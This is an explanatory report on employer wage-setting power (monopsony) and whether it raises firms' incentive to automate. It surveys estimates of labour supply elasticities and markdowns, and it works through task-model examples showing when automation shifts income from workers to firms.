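# Employer market power and the incentive to automate

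## What employer market power is, and two ways automation can save a firm money

Employer market power, also called monopsony, is an employer's ability to cut wages without losing all its workers. For decades most economists thought it was rare and expected it mainly in places like a small town with one dominant employer, but many now think it is common. Automation means using machines or software to do work that people did before. Economists long studied the two subjects separately. They have recently begun to ask whether employers who can set wages automate more than employers who must pay the market wage, and whether workers fare worse when they do.

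Theoretical models disagree about whether market power gives employers more or less reason to automate. Employers with market power pay lower wages, which gives them a reason to keep workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes the mechanism in its simplest form. A firm that automates saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the machine, so lower wages reduce both the saving and the incentive to replace workers. Balmaceda (2025), in *Automation, Artificial Intelligence, and Labor Market Power*, finds that fewer jobs are automated as employers' market power rises. Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023) reach the opposite result in *Monopsony and Automation*, where employers with power over wages have the stronger incentive to automate. Much depends on what a firm saves when a machine replaces a worker.

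### Power without a single employer

The word monopsony comes from *The Economics of Imperfect Competition*, which the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson published in 1933. She wanted a counterpart to "monopoly" for buyers, and the classicist B. L. Hallward helped her with the Greek, over afternoon tea according to Planet Money's *The hidden power keeping wages low* (2026). Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a survey of the field, translate the word literally as a single buyer of fish relish. Thornton (2004), in *Retrospectives*, traced the etymology and suggested several words that would have fitted "one buyer" better.

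Some later scholars reserved the term "monopsony" for markets with one employer because of the "mono". Robinson used it more broadly, for cases where the supply of labour to the firm is less than perfectly elastic, meaning that some workers stay when the wage drops. The modern definition follows hers. Caldwell and colleagues define employer power through the firm-level labour supply elasticity, η, which is the percentage change in a firm's workforce when that firm alone changes its wage by 1%. If η is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses 20% of its staff. In the textbook competitive market, η is infinite, and a firm that cuts pay by one cent loses all its workers. The lower η is, the more power the employer has. Caldwell and colleagues give an η below 10 as an example of a meaningful amount of power, and most of the estimates they collect lie between 1 and 4.

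η measures how workers respond when one firm changes its wage and other firms don't. If every employer in a city cut wages together, far fewer workers would quit, because they would have nowhere better to go.

Economists give three explanations for a low η. The oldest is that the market has few employers. In the Cournot model, the standard model of a few large firms competing for the same labour, a firm's η equals the market-wide elasticity of labour supply divided by the firm's share of employment. If the market-wide elasticity is 0.5, an employer with a tenth of the jobs has an η of 5, and an employer with half the jobs has an η of 1.

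Workers also differ in what they want from a job besides money. One lives around the corner, another likes her manager or needs the early shift, and neither will take a job across town for a slightly better wage. Finding another job also takes time and effort. People have to hear of the opening, apply, interview and risk rejection, so they choose among the few jobs they know about, however many exist. Caldwell and colleagues fit all three sources of employer power into one framework and judge that differences in taste are probably the most important, though they call the relative weight of the three an open question. If they are right, counting employers will miss much of employers' power, because even a big city with hundreds of firms has workers who prefer the one they are at.

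A firm can also have market power without using it. Under a binding minimum wage, a firm may pay its workers everything they add to revenue while its η stays as low as before. It would keep most of its workers if it cut their pay, but the law forbids the cut. If the minimum wage were removed, pay might fall.

### What one more worker costs

*Relationship of Monopsony and Monopoly to Perfect Competition* (Robinson, 1969), a chapter from a later printing of Robinson's book, describes a buyer who raises the price he has to pay for something by buying more of it. An employer can be such a buyer of labor.

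If a firm has 100 workers at $20 an hour and an η of 2, hiring one more worker, a 1% increase, requires a wage 0.5% higher, or 10 cents. The firm pays everyone the same, so raises for the existing 100 workers add $10 an hour. The new worker therefore costs about $30 an hour, made up of $20 in wages and $10 in raises for the others. Economists call this the marginal cost of labour. A firm with L workers at wage w has a payroll of wL. One more worker adds w plus L times the rise in the wage, which equals w(1 + 1/η).

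A firm that wants the most profit keeps hiring until the marginal cost of labour has risen to the marginal revenue product, the revenue that one more worker adds. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the wage rule:

w = η/(1 + η) × marginal revenue product

The table applies it to a worker who adds $30 an hour.

| η | Wage as a share of marginal revenue product | Hourly wage | Marginal cost of labour, as a multiple of the wage |
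|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $15 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 67% | $20 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 80% | $24 | 1.25 |
| infinite | 100% | $30 | 1.00 |

The gap between the wage and the marginal revenue product is the markdown. Papers report it in different ways, so their figures are easy to misread when compared. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) expresses the gap as a percentage of the wage, so an η of 2 gives a markdown of 50%. Byambasuren (2025) studied German manufacturers and reports that workers at the average firm receive 79 cents of each euro of marginal revenue product. From here on, this report uses the second convention, the wage as a share of marginal revenue product, so a lower number means a larger markdown.

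The rule rests on assumptions that real firms do not always meet. The firm must pay equal wages for equal work, because if it could pay a new hire more than its current workers, hiring would not force it to raise everyone's wages. Wages must also be its only means of attracting workers, and labour supply its only constraint. Caldwell and colleagues therefore warn against inferring η from an observed markdown, or a markdown from η.

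The table still shows that as η falls, the wage falls and the marginal cost of labour rises further above it. An employer with power pays low wages, but hiring another worker costs it more than that worker's wage, so it hires fewer people than a competitive firm would. Equitable Growth's *A primer on monopsony power* describes the result as fewer workers at lower wages. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) compares employer power to a tax on hiring, and notes in passing that it creates an incentive for excessive automation. The predicted effect on automation therefore depends on whether a firm compares the price of a machine with the wage or with the marginal cost of labour.

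### Tasks, machines and where the saving comes from

Most recent work on automation uses a task model. Production consists of many tasks, such as welding, painting, inspecting and ordering parts in a car plant. Within limits, either workers or machines can do each task, and the firm picks whichever is cheaper. Modellers rank the tasks by how well machines compare with people, from best to worst. Machines do the tasks at the top of the ranking, people do the rest, and automation moves the border between them. A better drill for a task machines already do is technical progress, but not automation in this sense.

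The automation threshold is the limit beyond which no machine can yet do the task at any price. A firm may automate everything up to that threshold and want to automate more, or it may stop earlier because workers are cheaper than machines. Employer power can change how much a firm automates only in the second case. In Azar and colleagues' model, once a firm has automated everything it can, more power over wages has no effect on its automation.

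Automation can save a firm money by letting it make the same product with fewer real resources, which is a resource saving. It can also save the firm money by leaving workers with less for the same work, which is a transfer. In a transfer, the firm gains what the workers lose, and society has no more goods than before.

Azar and colleagues show how a transfer arises when the firm sets wages. A firm that has to pay the market wage saves only that wage when it automates a job. The firm with 100 workers and an η of 2 saves the $20 wage and nearly $10 an hour more, because it no longer needs to attract a hundredth worker and can pay the other 99 about 10 cents less. In practice this would presumably mean smaller raises over time, since few firms cut pay outright. The extra $10 is a transfer from the 99 workers to the firm, since nobody works less or produces more for it.

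Acemoglu and Restrepo study a transfer that can arise even where the firm has no power over wages. Some jobs pay a worker rent, the part of the wage above what she could get elsewhere. Rents can come from unions, licensing rules, bargaining, or firms paying extra to keep effort up. Suppose a job pays $20 an hour, and the worker would both earn and produce $15 an hour in her next-best job. Her rent is $5. If a machine can do the work for $18, the firm saves $2 by using it, but the economy has spent $18 to free labour worth $15 and is $3 poorer. The firm's $2 gain is the $5 transferred from the worker minus the $3 wasted. If the machine costs $6 instead, the firm gains $14, of which $5 is still a transfer and $9 is a real saving.

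A worker can earn a rent even when her wage is marked down. For example, she may add $30 to revenue, earn $20, and be able to get only $15 elsewhere. The markdown is the $10 between what she adds and what she earns, and the rent is the $5 she earns above what she could get elsewhere.

The $18 machine and the $6 machine both cut costs, and both raise output per remaining employee because the firm produces the same output with one fewer employee. "Cost-cutting" and "productivity" therefore do not describe two different kinds of automation. If a manager reports that automation lowered costs or raised output per employee, we still can't tell whether the firm now uses fewer resources. That depends on what the machine costs and what the worker's time is worth in her next job, and firms seldom record the second.

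The distinction may matter a great deal for the economy as a whole. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the cost savings from automation would have raised total factor productivity in the United States (output relative to all inputs, including machines) by 3% between 1980 and 2016, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90% of this gain. The exact range is somewhat uncertain because it depends on their model, in which rents do not adjust fully when machines arrive.

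### So-so automation

Even when automation saves resources, the saving can be tiny. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on total output from two quantities: the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average cost saving on those tasks. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) bases its projection on the same two quantities. If a firm automates tasks that make up 5% of its costs, and machines do them 10% more cheaply, its total cost falls by 0.5%. If machines do them 70% more cheaply, total cost falls by 3.5%, though the same workers lose the same tasks in both cases.

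Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first kind "so-so automation", which displaces workers but costs barely less than they did. In Robohub's *study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkout tills and automated phone menus as examples. They cut a firm's costs slightly but give it no reason to hire anyone else or pay its other workers more.

The size of the saving matters to workers because automation affects their wages in opposite directions. It takes tasks away from them, which lowers demand for their labour. It also makes products cheaper, so that firms sell more and need more workers for the tasks that remain. In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, where each group of workers has its own tasks and no other group competes for them, the change in a group's average wage is approximately:

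(1/λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks automated) − rents lost

Here λ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Without rents, the group gains only if output grows by a larger percentage than the share of its work that machines have taken over. A 70% saving raises output, though not necessarily by enough, while a 10% saving raises it very little and displaces just as much work. Including rents makes the group's position worse, because the people who lose good jobs move to ordinary ones.

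A firm's measured cost saving includes any transfer, so the $18 machine that replaced a $20 worker appears as a 10% saving in the firm's books even though it is a loss to the economy. If employers with market power count lower pay for their remaining workers as a gain from automating, they could profit from buying machines that save few resources or none, and so-so automation would be more common where employers have more market power. This concern motivates much of the literature, and theory alone does not settle whether it is justified.

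### Three questions to keep apart

Whether employer power makes firms automate more is a question about **adoption**. In their theoretical work, Azar and colleagues disagree with Balmaceda about the answer. Testing this requires comparing machine purchases by firms with a low η and otherwise similar firms with a high η.

A separate question is whether employer power makes a given amount of automation more harmful to workers. If two towns install the same number of robots, workers may lose more in the town with fewer competing employers, because displaced workers there have fewer other places to work. Azar and colleagues' best-known empirical result addresses this question. They found that robots were associated with larger losses of jobs and wages in American local labour markets where employment was more concentrated. This does not show that employers in those markets bought more robots.

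The last question is about **feedback**, or whether automation itself raises employers' power. Byambasuren finds that exposure to industrial robots increased employers' power over routine workers in parts of East Germany where unions were weaker. Automation could have this effect even if powerful employers were the slowest to automate.

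## How much wage-setting power employers have

Employer power can have a noticeable effect on automation only if η is low in real labour markets. Caldwell and colleagues took one central estimate of η from each of 73 studies. The median is 1.9, the mean is 3.0, and half of the estimates fall between 1.2 and 3.7. Four estimates between 11 and 19 raise the mean, which is about 2.3 without them. Under the wage rule, a firm with an η of 1.9 pays about 66% of marginal revenue product, and a firm with an η of 3 pays 75%.

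Estimates of employers' wage-setting power depend a good deal on the method. The table leaves out those four studies and adds the wage the rule would imply at each median.

| Method | Studies | Mean η | Median η | Implied wage as a share of marginal revenue product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 7 | 1.96 | 2.13 | 68% |
| Wage shocks | 16 | 2.04 | 1.42 | 59% |
| Demand shocks | 9 | 4.14 | 3.87 | 79% |
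| Production functions | 6 | 3.02 | 2.23 | 69% |
| Calibrated models | 5 | 2.19 | 1.73 | 63% |
| Non-experimental comparisons | 26 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 60% |

### How researchers estimate it

The most direct method is to vary pay at random and count how many people take the work. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, studied Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the experiment that Caldwell and colleagues describe, the researchers posted 5,500 image-tagging tasks. Workers who finished a first task could tag more images at a randomly chosen rate of 5 to 15 cents each. η was only about 0.1, so 10% more pay brought in about 1% more workers. Dube and colleagues found similar results across five randomised experiments and a large set of task listings scraped from the site.

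Read literally, an η of 0.1 means that these employers pay 9% of what the work is worth to them, which is hard to believe. Someone who has just finished one batch of images will probably do a few more at almost any rate, and we can infer little from that about whether she would come back next month. Experiments with ordinary jobs give higher values. When the Mexican government randomly varied the salaries it offered to recruit staff for a regional development programme, η was 2.15, and Caldwell and colleagues consider this perhaps the cleanest estimate available. In experiments with Uber, drivers who could also work for its rival Lyft responded significantly more to higher pay than drivers who could not.

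Few employers let researchers randomise pay, so economists also look for events that raised wages at one firm but not at its competitors. The economist Nikhil Datta used living-wage rules that parts of London adopted between 2010 and 2018. The rules raised pay at one large private employer and at almost none of the firms it competed with for staff. For each 1% of extra pay, the number of recruits rose by about 3% and the rate at which staff left fell by about 1.6%. Adding the two gives an η of 4.6.

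In the best-known study of this type, Douglas Staiger, Joanne Spetz and Ciaran Phibbs estimated a very different η, 0.1. They looked at how nurse numbers changed after a 1990 law raised nurses' pay at American hospitals for military veterans by amounts that varied from place to place. The estimate measures employer power only if the hospitals wanted every nurse they could get at the new wage. A hospital on a fixed budget would have hired fewer nurses when they became more expensive, however many applied.

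Many studies have data only on departures, so they estimate the separation elasticity, which measures how strongly workers' rate of leaving responds to the wage, and double it to get η. Doubling works for a firm of stable size, where hires equal departures and a raise affects hiring about as much as it affects departures. It also doubles any error in the estimate. When several large American retailers introduced their own minimum wages, the separation elasticity was about 1, which gives an η of about 2. At a warehouse company that adopted a $15 minimum, it was 8.7, which gives an η of about 17.

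Demand-shock studies look at how a firm's employment and wages change when it needs more workers. Suppose a builder wins a government contract, takes on 8% more staff and raises wages by 2% to attract them. Dividing 8 by 2 gives a labor supply elasticity (η) of 4, roughly what one study of American procurement auctions found. The calculation assumes that higher wages alone attracted the new staff.

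Production-function studies use company accounts and do not observe workers' choices. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) uses census data on American manufacturing plants to compare what labour contributes to output with what it receives. Suppose that 1% more labour raises a plant's output by 0.36%, while wages make up 20% of its revenue. Dividing 0.36 by 0.20 gives a ratio of 1.8. The ratio would be 1 in a fully competitive economy, and it can exceed 1 because the plant underpays its workers or because it sells its products above cost.

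To separate these causes, the researchers do the same calculation for materials, which they assume plants buy in competitive markets. If 1% more materials raises output by 0.6% and materials take 50% of revenue, the ratio of 1.2 reflects only the high product price. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, the part due to employers' power over wages, so workers receive 1/1.5, or 67%, of their marginal revenue product.

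Yeh and colleagues find that workers at the average plant receive 65 cents of each dollar they add. *Monopsony in the U.S. Labor Market* (Hershbein, Macaluso and Yeh, 2019), an earlier and more detailed version of the paper, uses 1.4 million yearly plant records from 1976 to 2014. In that version, workers at the median plant receive 73 cents, and the figure ranges across industries from 42 cents in petroleum refining to 97 cents in clothing and leather. Much of the variation is between plants in the same industry.

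The estimated level of employers' wage-setting power is somewhat sensitive to how pay is measured. The main estimates leave out health and pension benefits, for which data begin only in 2002. Hershbein and colleagues say that including these benefits changes the results little, but it raises the workers' share at the median plant in 16 of their 18 industries. The share rises from 73 to 93 cents on the dollar in motor vehicles and from 57 to 78 cents in food.

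Automation can distort estimates of this kind. When a plant automates work, labour contributes less to output and takes a smaller share of revenue. If the estimated contribution falls by less than the true one, the plant will seem to underpay its workers more after automating, even if its power to set wages hasn't changed. Hershbein and colleagues let labour's contribution vary with each plant's mix of inputs, which probably captures part of this change, and they report that letting the technology change over time makes little difference. Researchers who find larger markdowns after automation still have to rule out this error.

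### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of employers' wage-setting power vary partly because nurses, drivers and builders work in different markets. But the methods also have biases, and for several of these we know whether they make the estimates too high or too low.

Firms that suddenly need more staff raise wages, but they may also advertise more widely, send recruiters to job fairs or improve working conditions. In a demand-shock study, hires that result from these other efforts look like responses to the wage, so the estimate of η is too high. Caldwell and colleagues think this may explain part of the gap between the mean estimate from demand shocks, 4.1, and the mean from wage shocks, 2.0. The bias can also go the other way if a firm that is doing well raises pay by more than it needs to.

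The older non-experimental studies probably underestimate η. They relate each worker's decision to leave to her own wage, which reflects her skills and experience as well as her employer's pay policy. *Monopsony in Movers* (Bassier, Dube and Naidu, 2022) uses Oregon records to follow workers who moved between firms and isolate the part of pay that comes from the firm. Its estimate of η is around 4, three to four times the estimate from individual wages.

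A pay change affects the size of a firm's workforce less in the short run than in the long run, because people take a while to find another job. In *Estimating labour market power*, Bassier and Manning (2025) use British records that link workers to firms, and estimate an η of 1 to 2 in the short run and 5 to 6 in the long run. (Caldwell and colleagues give Bassier and Manning's long-run range as 4 to 6.) The short-run value equals the long-run value multiplied by the quit rate. If a quarter of a firm's staff leave each year and the long-run η is 6, a 1% pay cut shrinks the workforce by 1.5% in the first year and eventually by 6%. Bassier and Manning show that studies which ignore timing estimate a blend of the short-run and long-run values. Experiments usually last days or weeks, which may be one reason their values are low.

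The long-run value of η is probably the right one for automation, since a firm that buys a machine expects to use it for years. If η is 5 to 6, the wage rule puts pay at 83 to 86% of marginal revenue product. The EPI, a Washington think tank focused on workers' pay, estimates a quit elasticity of 2 to 3 and similarly concludes that workers get about 80 to 85% of the value they produce.

Meta-analyses, in which researchers pool results and try to correct for weak methods, suggest still less power. Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen examined more than 1,000 estimates. According to a summary by CEPR, another Washington think tank, the separation-based estimates that follow best practice imply an η between 6.4 and 9.9, which means workers receive about 87 to 91% of their marginal revenue product. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of several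 meta-analyses, puts wages about 12% below marginal product.

Some studies estimate how much wages rise with employment and then invert the result, which gives a median η of around 14. These values are probably too high. If a firm becomes more popular for reasons unrelated to pay, such as a new train station next door, its workforce grows without a raise, which makes labour supply look more responsive to wages than it is.

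The median of 1.9 is therefore probably too low as a guide to lasting power, and the true value for a typical firm could be two or three times as high. The difference greatly affects how much a firm saves by automating. One more worker costs a firm 53% more than her wage if η is 1.9, because the firm must also raise everyone else's pay, but only 10% more if η is 9.9. Very few credible research designs give an η so high that the extra cost disappears.

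### What concentration captures and misses

Estimating η usually requires records that link workers to firms, which governments seldom publish. Measuring labour market concentration requires only a count of jobs or vacancies by employer, so many researchers use it as a substitute, including Azar and colleagues in their regional work on robots. They usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of employers' squared shares of jobs or vacancies. Ten employers of equal size give an HHI of 0.1, and two give 0.5.

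The Cournot model gives one reason to use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) as a measure of employers' wage-setting power. In that model, the average gap between marginal revenue product and the wage, as a percentage of the wage, equals the HHI divided by the market-wide elasticity of labour supply. If that elasticity is 0.5, an HHI of 0.1 means a gap of 20%, so workers receive 83% of marginal revenue product. With an HHI of 0.3, they receive 63%.

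Wages tend to be lower where employer concentration is higher. In a study of CareerBuilder job advertisements reviewed by CEPR, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of concentration was associated with 17% lower posted wages. Another study, which accounted for people's ability to change occupation, found that wages were only 3% lower at the 95th percentile than at the median, though the effect was about four times as large in occupations that are hard to leave as in those that are easy to leave. Studies of mergers are more convincing than either, because a merger changes the number of employers while the place stays the same. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found that wage growth slowed after hospital mergers that greatly increased concentration.

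Concentration does not measure employer power that comes from workers' tastes or from the difficulty of finding another job. In Oregon, Bassier and colleagues found that η varied little with concentration or between urban and rural areas. Datta found more employer power in rural areas of the UK, but he attributes it to people's dislike of commuting, which accounts for about a third of the markdown in his model.

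A high HHI can also result from competition. If an efficient firm draws workers away from its rivals by offering better pay, concentration and wages both rise. In standard models of job search, when workers can move more easily, more of them end up at high-paying firms, which grow larger. CEPR therefore argues that the link between concentration and wages is not causal, even in studies that use statistical techniques designed to isolate cause and effect.

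The index also depends heavily on how researchers define the market. When they sort vacancies by occupation and commuting area, the average American labour market has an HHI of 0.32 in one dataset and 0.44 in another. Both are above 0.25, the threshold competition authorities used for high concentration when CEPR wrote. When researchers instead sort census counts of jobs by industry and commuting area, the average is about 0.15.

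Local concentration and markdowns have also moved differently over time. Kevin Rinz found that average local concentration in the United States fell by about a quarter between 1976 and 2015. Yeh and colleagues found that markdowns in manufacturing shrank from the late 1970s to the early 2000s but have grown sharply since. Individual plants with a larger share of local jobs do have larger markdowns, by up to roughly 20%. Across whole local markets, though, Hershbein and colleagues found only a weak relationship, and they warn against using concentration as a proxy for employer power. Researchers who rely on concentration in a regional study may mistake a market with a few good employers for one where workers can't easily leave their jobs.

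### Power that employers do not use

All the percentages above that come from an estimate of η assume that firms pay as little as it allows, but many pay more. *The pass-through of monopsony power to wages* (Hirsch, Jahn and colleagues, 2024) used German administrative data to measure how much of firms' potential power actually lowers wages, and found an average of nearly 40%. If that proportion applied to the whole gap between pay and marginal revenue product, a firm with an η of 2 would pay very roughly 85% of marginal revenue product instead of 67%. This power lowers wages less at firms with collective bargaining or works councils (elected bodies that represent staff inside a company). Hirsch and colleagues find the problem most severe in low-wage labour markets.

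Norms of fairness can also keep firms from using their power to set wages. Caldwell and colleagues point to a study of American and Danish companies that brought in managers with business degrees. Wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, while productivity stayed the same. The firms could apparently have paid less earlier, but their previous managers, many of whom had risen through the ranks, had chosen not to.

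A firm may also pay more than it has to in order to get people to work hard. Suppose a worker would give up $1 an hour to avoid making an effort, and the firm catches and dismisses one in four of those who slack off. Slacking saves her $1 but carries a one-in-four risk of losing the job, so she will make the effort only if the job pays at least $4 an hour more than her next-best option. Caldwell and colleagues build a model on this idea. In one version, the firm pays workers their full marginal revenue product even though η is low. In another, higher pay attracts so many people who slack off that the firm pays even less than the simple wage rule predicts. The need to motivate staff therefore does not always protect wages. At one warehouse company, however, a raise did increase productivity and reduce quits.

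Not every firm sets a single wage. A firm that bargains with each worker separately can still pay workers less than the value they add, but it avoids most of the extra hiring cost that could give a powerful employer another reason to automate. In a German survey, most firms were willing to pay different wages to workers they considered equally productive. But many workers never negotiate, so pay may differ less in practice than the survey suggests.

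The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, offers a rough check on the size of markdowns. If firms paid workers their full marginal product, the labour share would equal labour's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises with 1% more labour. US estimates of this elasticity run from 0.63 to 0.81. Caldwell and colleagues multiply these by 0.75, the share of marginal revenue product that workers receive when η is 3, and get a labour share between 0.47 and 0.60. The lower end is well below the observed labour share. The median η of 1.9 gives a range of about 0.41 to 0.53, which fits worse. A long-run η of 6 gives 0.54 to 0.69, which is easier to reconcile with the data.

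Prices above cost would lower all these predictions, because they too reduce the share of revenue that goes to wages. But the check is not decisive, because the method used to estimate the output elasticities assumes that firms buy labour in competitive markets. If firms underpay workers, the method probably understates what labour contributes. Caldwell and colleagues conclude only that the full markdown from the wage rule cannot fully explain how firms set pay.

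### Office workers and other countries

Much of the best evidence concerns nurses, teachers, shop staff, warehouse workers and gig workers, while many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in offices. The few estimates for highly educated workers are above the median. Nina Roussille and Benjamin Scuderi estimated an η of about 4 for candidates on a hiring platform for tech workers, and Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson about 5 for American academics. At these values, the wage rule implies pay of 80 to 83% of marginal revenue product. Bassier and colleagues also find that low-wage workers respond less to pay when deciding whether to leave, so employers probably have somewhat less power over well-paid staff.

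However, a degree or an office job does not reliably protect people from employers' power over wages. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* reports that employers have more power over women, and over nurses and teachers, whose skills tie them to a few employers. Hershbein and colleagues estimated separate markdowns for factory production workers and for other staff, such as managers and administrators, and found neither group consistently worse off. In printing and publishing, production workers received 80 cents of each dollar they added and other staff received 49. In chemicals, production workers received 40 cents and other staff 63. Some tech companies have also colluded to hold down pay, though economists don't know how common such collusion is.

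Caldwell and colleagues do not break down their estimates by exposure to AI. There is some evidence that workers' separation elasticity fell after the release of ChatGPT, which is relevant to the feedback question. Otherwise, assumptions about employers' power over AI-exposed workers rest mostly on estimates for these related groups.

Estimates from other rich countries look broadly like the American ones, and those from poorer countries show at least as much employer power. In Brazil, Mayara Felix estimates that wages were about 50% of marginal revenue product, which corresponds to an η of 1. Among Brazilian textile workers, Garima Sharma found an η of 1.2 for women and 2.7 for men, and that firms offered too few of the working conditions women value. A study of Colombian manufacturers gives an η of about 2.5.

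Evidence on trends in employers' power is thinner and mixed. Webber's *Labor Market Competition and Employment Adjustment over the Business Cycle* uses data covering most American jobs and finds that workers' responsiveness to pay (η) has fallen from 1.20 to 1.01 since the late 1990s, most steeply during the financial crisis. The very tight American labour market after the pandemic made workers more responsive again. In Britain, employers' power has stayed constant or fallen, according to Economics Observatory's *What do we know about labour market power in the UK*.

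Laws can also change η quickly. Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates once had great difficulty changing employers, even at the end of a contract. After a reform made it easier to move when a contract expired, η rose from about 1 to 2.5. If employers there had been using all their wage-setting power, wages would have risen from 50% to 71% of marginal revenue product under the wage rule.

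## Theory: why an employer that sets wages may automate more

In the model of Azar and colleagues, powerful employers automate more because their high marginal cost of labour matters more than the low wages they pay. Hold-up theory also suggests that they automate more, because an employer with strong bargaining power keeps more of what a machine earns. The extra machines can waste resources in Azar and colleagues' model, but in hold-up theory they may be worth their cost, because fear of hold-up can stop an employer from buying worthwhile machines.

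### Comparing a machine with the last worker

Azar and colleagues add employer power to the task model. Employers have this power because workers don't regard jobs at different firms as interchangeable. All firms sell the same product at the market price and rent machines at the market rate.

Let R be the rent on one machine, and let a be the number of machines needed to match one worker in a given task. Tasks run from those where a is low, which are easy to automate, to those where it is high. A firm that takes the wage w as given automates every task up to the one where

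a = w / R

A firm that sets its own wage automates up to the task where

a = w(1 + 1/η) / R

Suppose a machine rents for $10 an hour and the wage is $20. A wage-taking firm automates any task in which two machines or fewer can replace a worker. If η is 2, a wage-setting firm's marginal cost of labour is $30, so it automates tasks that need up to three machines per worker. In a task that needs 2.5 machines, it pays $25 in rent to replace a $20 worker, but it still profits because employing fewer workers lets it pay the remaining ones a lower wage.

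However, this comparison makes the effect look more certain than it is, because both firms pay $20. In a competitive market, the same workers would earn more, which would give firms a stronger reason to automate. To find out whether employer power raises automation, we have to let the wage change too.

### One local market, with and without machines

Suppose the marginal revenue product in a local market is 40 − L dollars an hour, where L is the number of workers, so each additional worker adds a dollar less than the one before. To attract L workers, employers must pay a wage of L dollars, which makes η equal to 1. A machine can do one worker's job for $24 an hour. (Fractions of a worker stand for part-time staff.)

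If many firms compete for these workers, they hire until the value the last worker adds equals her wage. This happens at 20 workers and $20 an hour. The firms don't automate, because a machine costs $24 and a worker costs $20.

Now suppose there is only one employer. Its payroll is L × L, so one more worker adds about 2L to its costs. Without machines, it hires until 40 − L equals 2L, which gives 13.33 workers at $13.33 an hour. The last worker adds $26.67 to its costs, so a $24 machine is cheaper. If it can buy machines, it cuts its workforce until the marginal cost of labour is also $24, which happens at 12 workers and a wage of $12. It then adds machines until another one would bring in less than $24, at 16 units of work, so it buys 4 machines.

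The table shows who gains, in dollars an hour. Worker surplus is what workers earn above the least they would accept.

| | Workers | Machines | Wage | Profit | Worker surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive market | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Single employer, no machines | 13.33 | 0 | 13.33 | 266.67 | 88.89 | 355.56 |
| Single employer, machines at $24 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 272 | 72 | 344 |

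The machines raise profit by $5.33 and lower worker surplus by $16.89, so society is worse off overall. About 2.67 of the four machines do work that nobody did before, because the employer was holding down its hiring. These cost $64 and bring in $67.56, so they are not wasteful. The other 1.33 machines replace workers. They cost $32, while the workers who leave were earning only $17.78 in total. The firm would lose money on these machines if it did not also pay the remaining 12 workers $1.33 an hour less, which saves it another $16.

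Employer power has two opposing effects on the incentive to automate. It lowers the wage from $20 to $13.33, which by itself makes machines less attractive. It also reduces employment, which leaves valuable work undone and raises what the last worker hired adds from $20 to $26.67. The firm hires until the marginal cost of another worker reaches that same amount. Machines that cost between $20 and $26.67 are therefore worth buying for the single employer but not for competitive firms. A comparison at a fixed wage misses this because it leaves out the fall in employment.

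The result disappears if employment cannot fall, or if a fall in employment doesn't raise the last worker's value. In the basic model in *Labor Market Monopsony*, Kline's (2025) review of the theory, every worker adds the same amount. If that amount is $30, competitive employers pay $30 and a single employer hires until the marginal cost of labour is also $30, so both would start buying machines at the same price. In Azar and colleagues' model, if everyone worked regardless of the wage, employer power would lower pay but leave automation unchanged.

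Azar and colleagues' proof implies a formula for the size of the effect. At a given level of automation, when the factor 1 + 1/η rises by 1%, the value of more labour relative to more machinery rises by approximately

φ / (λ + φ(1 − s)) percent

Here φ is the elasticity of labour supply to the whole market, λ again measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and s is labour's output elasticity. Their simulations use φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7. If s is 0.6, the formula gives 0.56%. A fall in η from 4 to 2, which raises the factor by 20%, would then make labour about a tenth more valuable relative to machinery. If φ were zero, the fall in η would have no effect.

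Cheaper machines can raise total surplus even when a powerful employer buys them. In the example, machines reduce total surplus only if they cost between about $19 and $26.67. At $16, the employer would buy 16 machines and keep 8 workers. Total surplus would rise to 384, but worker surplus would fall to 32.

The size of the waste also depends on what displaced workers do next. The example assumes that a worker who would accept $13 elsewhere would also produce only $13 there. Kline points out that this may be wrong when employer power comes from the difficulty of finding a job, because her next employer may also pay her less than she produces. If she would produce $22 in her next job, replacing her with a $24 machine wastes $2 an hour instead of $11. The firm's incentive to automate is the same in both cases.

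### When machines become able to do more

The discussion so far has assumed that machines can do any job at a price. But new technology often raises the automation threshold, which means machines can do tasks they couldn't do before. Azar and colleagues compare the effects of such an advance in two economies that differ only in employer power.

The advance changes nothing if employers in both economies had already stopped short of the old threshold because workers were cheaper. If employers in both had instead automated everything they could, they automate the newly possible tasks too, and job losses may be larger in the more competitive economy. A likely reason is that hiring costs powerful employers more, so they save more on each newly automated task. The larger saving leads them to expand production, which offsets more of the job losses.

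The advance can also affect only the economy with powerful employers. This happens when those employers had automated everything possible and wanted to go further, while competitive employers had stopped earlier by choice. Jobs then disappear only where employers are powerful, which is how Azar and colleagues interpret their regional results on robots. In the model, the advance can never affect only the competitive economy, because employer power always raises the desired level of automation.

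Azar and colleagues ran simulations to see which outcome is more likely, using values of η between 1 and 5 and 10,000 random automation thresholds for each value. When machines could always do about 33% of tasks, the threshold limited how much every employer automated, and employer power reduced the job losses. When the threshold varied between 33% and 45% of tasks, it limited powerful employers more often than competitive ones, and employer power increased the losses.

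The model therefore makes a clear prediction about adoption but not about job losses. When only powerful employers respond to an advance, their job losses are larger because they automate more tasks, which is not evidence that each machine eliminates more jobs. Where the threshold binds, an advance always lowers the labour share and raises output per worker, but employment and wages can rise if production expands enough.

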